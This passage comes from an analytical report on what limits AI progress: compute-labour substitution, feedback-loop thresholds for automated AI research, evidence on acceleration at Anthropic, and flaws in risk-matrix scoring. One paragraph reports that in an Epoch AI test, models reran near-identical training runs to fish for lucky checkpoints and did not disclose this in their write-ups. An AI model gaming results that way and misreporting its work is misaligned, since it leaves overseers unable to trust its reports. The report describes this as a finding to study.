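When several paths could reach the target, the critical-path calculation needs another step. Each path takes as long as its slowest chain of necessary jobs, but the target arrives when the fastest path succeeds:

time to target = shortest time among the paths

Suppose larger training runs would reach the target in eight years and automated research in six. If cheaper power shortened the first path by one year, the target date would not change. If it shortened that path by three years, the target would be reached in five years, one year earlier. Power could therefore be the most severe constraint on larger training runs and still have little path importance. In practice, automated research needs power too, so the analyst has to ask how cheaper power would affect every path.

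Analysts rarely know which path will be fastest, so they should rate each constraint separately for each path before applying their own probabilities. In the invented example below, two analysts agree on how many years easing each constraint would save if a given path were the main one. The first analyst gives larger training runs a 60% chance of being the main path, automated research 30% and a new paradigm 10%. The second gives them 30%, 50% and 20%.

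| Constraint | Larger training runs | Automated AI research | New paradigm | First analyst's average | Second analyst's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| Chips | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Evaluation | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The first analyst ranks power highest and evaluation lowest, and the second does the reverse. If they published only their averages, they would appear to disagree about power and evaluation when they disagree only about the path. Publishing the separate ratings lets readers substitute their own probabilities. It also shows that easing the power constraint could save two years or nothing, while easing the chip constraint would save at least half a year on every path. Someone who trusted neither set of probabilities and had to pick one constraint to work on could reasonably choose chips.

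Models improved a good deal in the year to mid-2026, while the largest publicly known training run stayed the same size. That is some reason to give less weight to ever larger runs, although a company may have completed a bigger one in secret. It is a weaker reason to lower the rating for chips, because developers also use them to run experiments and AI systems that do research.

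## Measuring importance in AI research: compute, labour and elasticities

A developer that wants better algorithms can hire researchers, buy chips for their experiments or run AI systems that do some of the research. To compare these inputs, economists use an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute for experiments produces 0.4% more research, the elasticity of research with respect to compute is 0.4. If that elasticity stays constant, doubling the compute multiplies research by 2⁰·⁴, or about 1.3.

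A company's budget gives a rough idea of its elasticities. If an extra dollar spent on chips produced more research effort than an extra dollar spent on salaries, the company could gain by moving money to chips. Once it has found the best split, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, provided that doubling every input doubles research effort. So if salaries are a third of the research budget, 1% more labour yields about 0.33% more research effort. Outsiders seldom have the spending figures to make this estimate.

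### Complements and substitutes

An elasticity describes the effect of a small change from today's mix of inputs, but automation could increase research labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same. The effect of such a large change would depend on how well one input can replace the other. Compute and labour are *complements* if more researchers are of little use without the compute to run more experiments, and *substitutes* if researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by planning experiments more carefully.

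The usual formula for research effort from compute *K* and labour *L* is

effort = (*γK*ʳ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

The weight *γ* is the importance of compute at the starting point. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that *σ* is the same for every mix of inputs. The inputs are complements when *σ* is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*ᵞ*L*¹⁻ᵞ, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. When *σ* is 0, it becomes the fixed-proportions formula that describes the parts of a chip.

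Suppose both weights are ½, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 100. If *σ* is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 2. If *σ* is 2, then *r* is ½ and effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30.

| Labour | Effort, *σ* = 0 | Effort, *σ* = 0.5 | Effort, *σ* = 1 | Effort, *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
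| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With *σ* at 0.5, effort can never exceed 2 unless compute increases too. The elasticity of effort with respect to labour starts at 0.5 in all of the last three columns, so an analyst who measured only today's elasticity could not tell which case applied. By the time labour reaches 100, the elasticity has fallen to 0.01 if *σ* is 0.5 and risen to 0.91 if *σ* is 2.

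### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. By an intelligence explosion they mean explosive growth in the quality of algorithms after AI can replace human researchers, with the stock of chips held fixed. In their model,

yearly improvement in algorithms = constant × *A*ᵃ × effortᵇ

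*A* is the quality of existing algorithms. The exponent *a* measures how past progress affects further progress, and *b* allows for some waste when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows with *A*.

If compute and labour are substitutes, growth explodes when *a* + *b* is above 1. If they are complements, the fixed supply of compute caps effort, and growth explodes only when *a* alone is above 1. With *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.8, for example, growth explodes if the inputs are substitutes and slows if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that *a* is above 1, because a constant staff of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any AI.

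Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute. When compute became cheaper relative to wages, a company with a high *σ* should have bought much more of it per employee. If the relative price of compute halved, research compute per employee would rise about sixfold with a *σ* of 2.58 (2²·⁵⁸) and stay the same with a *σ* of 0.

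Whitfill and Wu's baseline model gives an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. Their other model replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and it gives −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

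The models give different results because compute became cheaper while frontier AI models became larger. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls 20-fold, a company's largest training run grows 1,000-fold, and its research compute per employee grows 400-fold. A frontier-sized experiment would cost 50 times as much as before, and the company could run fewer per employee.

| Input | Price relative to wages | Amount per employee | Implied *σ* |
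|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Falls 20-fold | Rises 400-fold | log 400 ÷ log 20 = 2.0 |
| Frontier-sized experiments | Rises 50-fold | Falls 2.5-fold | log 2.5 ÷ log 50 = 0.23 |

Eager demand for cheap compute therefore explains the purchases in one model, while reluctant spending on expensive experiments explains the same purchases in the other. Which model is right depends on whether researchers need to test ideas at close to frontier scale.

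Both estimates also rest on a weak measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the ratio was constant, its size does not affect the estimates, but a change over time would distort them both. Even the 2024 ratio is uncertain. Another estimate for that year, 90% for experiments and 10% for final training runs, implies a ratio of nine to one, which is 27 times higher, although the two figures may define research and training differently. If the true ratio had fallen 27-fold over the period in the example, the implied *σ* would be about 0.9 for compute and 1.1 for experiments, which would move each estimate to the other side of 1.

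The assumption weakens the −0.10 estimate more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run never changes, and only the number of employees can vary. The estimate then reflects how headcount moved with prices, after adjusting for training compute, and isn't based on any observed choice between hiring people and running more experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

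The 2.58 estimate rests on better data but is not robust either. With data only from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49 with a standard error of nearly 0.7, so it no longer rules out complements. With another way of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89, which points to complements. These results leave *σ* almost as uncertain as before. They are more useful for identifying what would settle the question, which is how large an experiment has to be.

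### Feedback loops and the 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues represent AI progress as a graph in which each link is an elasticity, so they don't need to know the whole formula. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop to find its strength, then add the strengths to find the total.

In their basic model of AI research, better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which speeds up research. So

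total = direct effect of algorithms on further improvement + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on further improvement)

Suppose that making algorithms 1% better directly speeds up their yearly improvement by 0.3%. It also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% gain in AI capability speeds up improvement by 0.5%. The total elasticity is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Doubling the quality of algorithms then raises yearly improvement by a factor of only 2⁰·⁷, or about 1.6, so percentage growth slows down. If AI took over more of the research and the 0.5 rose to 1, the total would be 1.1, and percentage growth would accelerate without more people or chips.

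To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three terms, which must exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration:

1. *The return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1.
2. *The effect of capability on research effort* is the unknown. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.
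3. *The effect of algorithms on capability* is about 6.5. They infer it from the relation between training compute and index scores, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

The second term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4¹ᐟ¹⁶ ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% a point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive.

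Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour. If labour and experiments have equal weight and *σ* is 1, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4%.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research effort still triples each year, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If effort had grown tenfold while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would be 32%. Effort may well be growing faster now, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

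The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff now informally report a twelvefold productivity gain from internal models. If the index rose by fewer than eight points while the reported gain went from fourfold to twelvefold, the recent gain would be above 15% a point. But these are impressions from surveys, and people may not mean the same thing by "twelve times as productive" as by "four times".

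Even a total above 1 might not last. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts, each using half the compute, and AI is good at making only one of them more efficient. Even if that part came to need no compute at all, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with algorithms that take few resources to check, such as those that make a finished model run faster.

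### Has research at Anthropic already accelerated?

More recently, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

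The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the conclusion that matters most here.

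Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses elasticities to work out how much AI must have helped researchers if the central estimate of a doubling is right. Larger training runs also contribute to capability, so algorithms must have been improving more than twice as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a factor of two to three. If labour and experiments matter equally and *σ* is 1, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold by now, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report.

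If *σ* were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights, extra labour alone could at most have doubled research effort, so algorithmic progress could not have accelerated threefold without extra compute. If METR's estimate is right, either labour can replace experiments more easily than a *σ* of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic's research compute also grew faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026) favours the second explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't account for the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵. Quadrupling labour alone raises progress 2.1-fold,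 while quadrupling both inputs raises it fourfold. If research compute grew in step with labour, labour accounts for only about 55% of their joint effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

This calculation is based on an assumption about what Anthropic would sensibly have done, and figures for its research compute would be much better evidence. METR's result also does not show a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic was gaining people and chips at the same time.

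### What AI researchers name as the limit

AI researchers mention compute more often than any other input when asked what could hold back automated research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Sixteen discussed possible constraints. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five.

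Some interviewees saw a compute limit as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. The number of mentions therefore shows how familiar the constraint is, but is weak evidence of its severity. The sample was also not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of their 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts.

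In 15 interviews, the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can already generate many. If AI lacks this judgement, people will have to provide it, and labour will remain a constraint however many AI systems a company runs.

### Tests of research judgement

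In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to try to beat a strong existing method. The test used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a technique by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

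On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after excluding improvements that came from chance and adjusting for Sol's method, which made training much slower. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, which Fable 5 described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither write-up made this clear, so a person would have to check all such work, which takes up some of the labour that AI is supposed to save.

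Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did better but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's technique. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Exposure to the idea was not enough to match the result, which complicates the interviewees' view that ideas are the hard part. However, the comparison is demanding because the human technique was a published success, and many human research projects of the same size would probably fall short of it too.

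In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a less defined task. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results.

The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. When automated reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with time left and more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. This suggests that more of the same resources would not have helped, because judgement was the tighter constraint in these two projects.

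Two projects is a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that members of their team are known for doubting explosive AI progress. Some of the failures may have come from the software that organised the agents' work, which developers can improve without a better model.

METR found a similar weakness in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are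 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's work and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Anthropic reports a more favourable comparison for its own models, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing the project for a week, so this result is consistent with the failures of the agents that worked alone.

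Weak judgement also does not contradict METR's estimate of a doubled pace. AI can speed up research a great deal while people choose the questions, and the gain then depends on how much of the work is left to them. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Kirgis and colleagues invoke a rule from computing called Amdahl's law:

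speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster, research goes only about twice as fast. If AI does the same for 95% of the work, research goes about 17 times as fast. The first result matches the earlier one for *σ* = 0.5 because the two formulas are identical when the weights are equal. Amdahl's law therefore assumes that tasks are complements. It suits steps that must happen in sequence, but overstates the limit if AI can do more of one task to reduce the need for another.

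### Compute once AI does the research

Suppose AI systems overcome these weaknesses and can do everything a human researcher does. They run on chips, so a developer must divide its research compute between the AI researchers and their experiments. Twice as many chips would allow twice as much of both, and research effort would double whatever the value of *σ*. More chips would therefore matter a great deal even if labour could easily replace experiments. The dispute is about what happens if the number of chips stays fixed and only better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers.

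People who expect compute to limit AI progress argue that researchers need it to test their ideas. If a hundred times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a hundredth of the compute for experiments. As frontier models grow, each realistic test also uses a larger share of the total compute.

The best argument against a compute limit is that good researchers need less compute for each discovery. They can discard weak ideas before testing them, and learn from small experiments what would happen in large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a researcher who can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one frontier experiment. However, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the limit on how much research the chips can support without removing it. Research effort then levels off again unless AI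 keeps getting better at making such predictions.

Small experiments also mislead if an algorithm works well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that much past algorithmic progress came from such algorithms. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula, capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing until the developer has more compute. In that case, automated researchers could produce many better algorithms that nobody could use yet.

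But developers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them. They expected every training run to be larger than the last, so methods that worked well at larger scale were the most valuable. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work at the current size. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist.

Those who doubt the limit also point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, the same chips can test twice as many models of that capability. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, developers also use the method to build a more capable frontier model with all of their training compute, so an experiment at the new frontier takes as much compute as one at the old frontier did. This answers the objection only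 if researchers have to keep testing near the frontier. If they can learn enough from models of last year's capability, each improvement in algorithms lets them run more experiments.

A developer can also get more compute for research by taking it from customers. Ten of Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned this choice, and one suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But if half of a company's chips serve customers, moving them all to research doubles its research compute only once, and the company gives up the revenue that would have paid for new chips. More capable AI should raise that revenue and finance further growth in compute, but new chips and data centres take years to arrive. Buying more compute is therefore a much slower way to relieve the limit than improving software.

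A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice of both. A doubling is probably too small to tell them much. If labour and compute have equal weights, twice the labour raises effort by 33% when *σ* is 0.5 and by 46% when *σ* is 2, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two. With ten times the labour, the gains are 82% and 333%. Companies could test a tenfold increase much more cheaply with AI researchers than with people.

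## Combining the ratings in one table

A company or government that wants to speed up or slow down AI progress has to compare many constraints, few of which have an estimated ceiling in FLOP or an estimated elasticity. Analysts therefore often put rough ratings side by side. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, published such a table in May 2026. It rates 13 inputs to AI on tightness, direction (whether the shortage is getting better or worse), time to relief, cost and concentration of supply. The wiki calls these ratings subjective judgements.

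A table of these ratings can show that one input is very tight but easing, while another is looser but would take ten years to expand. Deciding which of the two matters more requires combining the columns, and the published rankings disagree about which constraint comes first.

### Three published rankings

*Cross-Cutting Analysis*, part of The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous report on the AI supply chain, scores 38 possible failures from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard they would be to see coming, then multiplies the three scores. Three suppliers tie for first with 160: Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics for the machines that print the most advanced chips; Trumpf, which makes the lasers for those machines; and TSMC. SK Hynix's memory comes fifteenth.

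Octolyra's *AI bottlenecks are rotating from chips into systems*, a web page for investors, ranks high-bandwidth memory first and advanced packaging second. Its score adds points for strong evidence, among other things, and subtracts them for claims that are hard to verify. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, ranks power and grid connections first, with a severity of 10 out of 10.

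The ratings differ partly because they measure different things. The Machine Behind AI rates how much would go wrong if a supplier failed, so a sole supplier can rate high even if it delivers on time and may not be slowing AI progress today. Octolyra's ratings are meant to show investors what to research first.

*The Machine Behind AI* describes the queue for grid connections as already binding, yet ranks it only twelfth, with 112 points. Since 112 isn't divisible by 9 or 10, none of the three scores multiplied to get it can be above 8, including the one for likelihood, even though developers are already waiting. The queue presumably also gets a low score for being hard to foresee, because everyone knows about it. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) objects that such scoring gives a much lower number to a hazard that is easier to detect, even though the hazard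 itself is no smaller.

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks in a table without scoring them, and leave the importance of each as an open question. The table therefore can't be mistaken for a ranking, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose among the bottlenecks.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

A rating from 1 to 5 is usually *ordinal*, which means that the numbers show only the order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were.

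Suppose an analyst rates two constraints on severity, remaining shortfall (how much of the shortage nobody has yet relieved) and path importance.

| Constraint | Severity | Remaining shortfall | Path importance | Product of the scores | Product if each step is a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 16 × 1 × 16 = 256 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 | 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 |

If the analyst multiplies the scores, B leads by 36 to 25. But if each step on the scale stands for a doubling, the five ratings mean 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and multiplying those values puts A ahead by 256 to 128, even though the analyst's opinion of the two constraints is the same. Doubling is at least as plausible as equal steps, because delays in AI range from weeks to decades, and a five-point scale can cover that range only if its steps grow.

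Adding the original scores also puts A ahead, by 11 to 10. On the doubling scale, each extra point doubles the product, so ranking by the product gives the same order as ranking by the sum of the scores. Adding or multiplying the scores therefore assumes something about what one step means. The Machine Behind AI multiplies and Octolyra adds, and readers can't tell whether either is right without knowing what their steps mean.

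Multiplying the columns is fine when they contain real quantities. If there is a 50% chance that power will delay a project by two years, the average delay is 0.5 × 2 = 1 year.

If B scores at least as high as a third constraint in every column, and higher in at least one, B ranks above it no matter what each step on the scales represents. A and B can't be ordered this way, because A scores higher on severity and importance but lower on shortfall.

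### The dispute over risk scores in engineering

Engineers and risk analysts have long argued about such scores. Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a grid that combines ratings for frequency and severity into a single level of risk. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Such a matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller one.

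Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would arguably give both the top rating for frequency, but it would class the small spills as negligible in severity and rate them medium overall, while rating the large one high. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. A table of AI constraints could contain the same mistake. For example, a research team that waits two days for chips before each of a hundred successive experiments loses 200 days, more than a team that waits three months once.

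Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than chance if its two ratings tend to move in opposite directions. AI constraints could well behave like this, because companies spend most on relieving the most severe shortages. Suppose severity and remaining shortfall, each measured from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75. An analyst calls any value above 0.5 "high", then rates a constraint "medium" if one of its values is high and "low" if neither is.

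| Severity | Remaining shortfall | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |

Under these assumptions, every constraint rated medium has a smaller product than every constraint rated low, so working on the medium ones first would be worse than choosing the order at random.

The Machine Behind AI's method comes from *failure mode and effects analysis*, which engineers developed to find out how a product or process might fail. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method seriously flawed, and Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain several of the faults. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers, so very different failures often tie. The same small change can also move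 the number by different amounts. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising the first score, severity, by one point brings the first set to 256 and the second only to 216.

The Machine Behind AI acknowledges that its scores are ordinal and advises readers to treat them as rough tiers. But the boundary of its critical tier is unclear. It defines a critical bottleneck as one with more than 140 points, yet the tier includes large power transformers, which score 135.

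Shebl and colleagues also compared scores with reported incidents. Two hospital teams had listed and scored what could go wrong when staff gave patients two antibiotics. The researchers found 22 relevant reports in three years of the hospitals' incident database. The teams' likelihood scores had little relation to how often staff had reported each failure. This is an imperfect test of the scores, because incident databases contain only what staff choose to report. It is harder to excuse both teams for not listing missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. No method of combining scores can correct for a constraint that is missing from the table.

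### The case for rough scores

Krisper would replace risk matrices with a simulation that uses an estimated range for each quantity, much as Epoch AI does for chip components. This works only if the analyst can estimate the ranges. For a missing ability such as original insight, the estimates might be as arbitrary as a score of 4 out of 5 but look more precise.

The statistician Donald Wheeler called all risk priority numbers "nonsense" in a reply to readers of *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011). But he also wrote that when a product isn't yet in production and data are unavailable, the exercise can reveal something that people have overlooked, and "beats the alternative of doing nothing". He recommends sorting by severity and using the other scores to break ties, as if the three scores were the digits of one number. A then becomes 515 and B becomes 334, so A comes first. If the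 analyst puts remaining shortfall first instead, A becomes 155 and B stays at 334, so B comes first. This method's ranking also depends on the analyst's choice, but readers can see which score was put first. The method can still give odd results, such as putting 811 above 799, as one of Wheeler's readers pointed out.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were mostly the rarer ones, which is the situation Cox considered dangerous. The matrix still separated them correctly. Infections rated medium had calculated risks of 40 and 90, and those rated low had calculated risks between 0.003 and 3. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added invented cases.

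This is limited support, because the calculated risks used the same judgements of severity as the matrix, so the two were likely to agree, and a thousandfold range inside one category is a poor basis for setting priorities. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* similarly recommends them for drawing attention to serious issues that then need closer study, but not as the only method for complex issues.

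For AI, rough scores are therefore a reasonable way to decide which of 13 inputs deserve a proper estimate, but they can't show that the third-ranked input matters more than the fourth.

### Nested inputs and the next constraint

Better scales would not remove two other faults, because they come from the way the rows relate to each other.

Suppose a memory shortage delays a training run by one year. If an analyst lists memory, chips and compute separately, the same year appears in all three rows, because the memory shortage limits the supply of chips, which limits compute. The rows add up to three years, but more memory would bring the run forward by only one. Even if nobody adds them, three rows near the top make hardware look like three problems, while an equally severe power shortage gets a single row.

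The Machine Behind AI separately scores three companies in one supply chain. Zeiss supplies optics to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and ASML supplies TSMC. Their scores are 160, 150 and 160, although a long stoppage at Zeiss would eventually affect all three. The rows are not completely redundant, since an earthquake in Taiwan could stop TSMC while Zeiss worked normally. To avoid double counting, an analyst can give each row only the delay that would remain if the inputs nested inside it were plentiful. For example, the row for chips would cover logic and packaging but not memory.

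Columns can also overlap. Krisper notes that two scales that always agree provide no more information than one. If an analyst measures severity and path importance against the same target, both may reflect only the length of the delay. Multiplying them would then count the delay twice, so a constraint with twice the delay of another would appear four times as serious.

The other fault comes from rating constraints one at a time. In the earlier chip example, doubling memory alone added 1 million chips a year and doubling packaging alone added none, but doubling both added 5 million. Rating each input separately would give packaging a zero and miss most of the available gain.

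One way to divide the joint gain is the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which they could be relieved. If memory comes first, it adds 1 million chips and packaging then adds 4 million. If packaging comes first, it adds nothing and memory then adds 5 million. The averages are 3 million for memory and 2 million for packaging. The figure for packaging could mislead a buyer who can afford only one of the two, because packaging alone would add nothing. It is more useful to name the constraint that would bind next and say how much the current one must be relieved before that happens.

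### What a checkable entry states

"Power: 10 out of 10" can't turn out to be wrong. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains advice from the European Food Safety Authority, warns that the output of a matrix is useful only if it has a clear meaning, preferably a quantitative one. An entry about AI has a clear meaning if it states six things:

- the target, such as a training run of a given size
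- the actor who is trying to reach it
- the date by which the actor would reach it without the constraint
- a measure of the constraint that someone else could look up or repeat
- the estimated delay, with a range
- the constraint that would bind next.

The delay is the most important part and the hardest to check, because nobody can observe when the actor would have reached the target without the constraint. The other parts allow indirect tests. If the developer completes the run on time with no more power than the analyst expected, the estimated delay was wrong. If the constraint eases and the one named as next becomes tight, the analyst probably understood the system. Epoch AI's data for 2025 fit this pattern, since memory tightened as packaging loosened, but an analyst would deserve more credit for naming memory in advance.

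### Four entries

The table below applies this format to four constraints, using estimates from earlier sections. A blank cell means there is no good basis for an estimate.

| | Memory | Power | Human-written text | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | More than 25 gigawatts of new AI servers in a year | A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | The same training run | A released model with an AGI score above 95% |
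| Actor | The whole industry | The US developer with the most power | Any one developer | Any company |
| Date | 2027 | 2030 | 2030 | End of 2028 |
| Measure | High-bandwidth memory for at most 25 gigawatts of servers a year | About 8 gigawatts available; 6 needed for a seven-month run, 17 for a 72-day run | About 300 trillion usable tokens; about 800 trillion needed | GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for memory storage in 2025 |
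| Estimated delay | | None on the central estimate; 10% chance of more than 1.7 years (judgement) | | |
| Binds next | Packaging or logic (judgement) | Chips (judgement) | Compute (judgement) | Visual reasoning (judgement) |

**Power** is the only one of the four with enough published figures to estimate a delay. At the bottom of Epoch AI's 80% interval for power across the United States, the developer could complete a run only a tenth as large as planned. If the power ceiling then rose fourfold a year, the delay would be

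log(10) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.7 years

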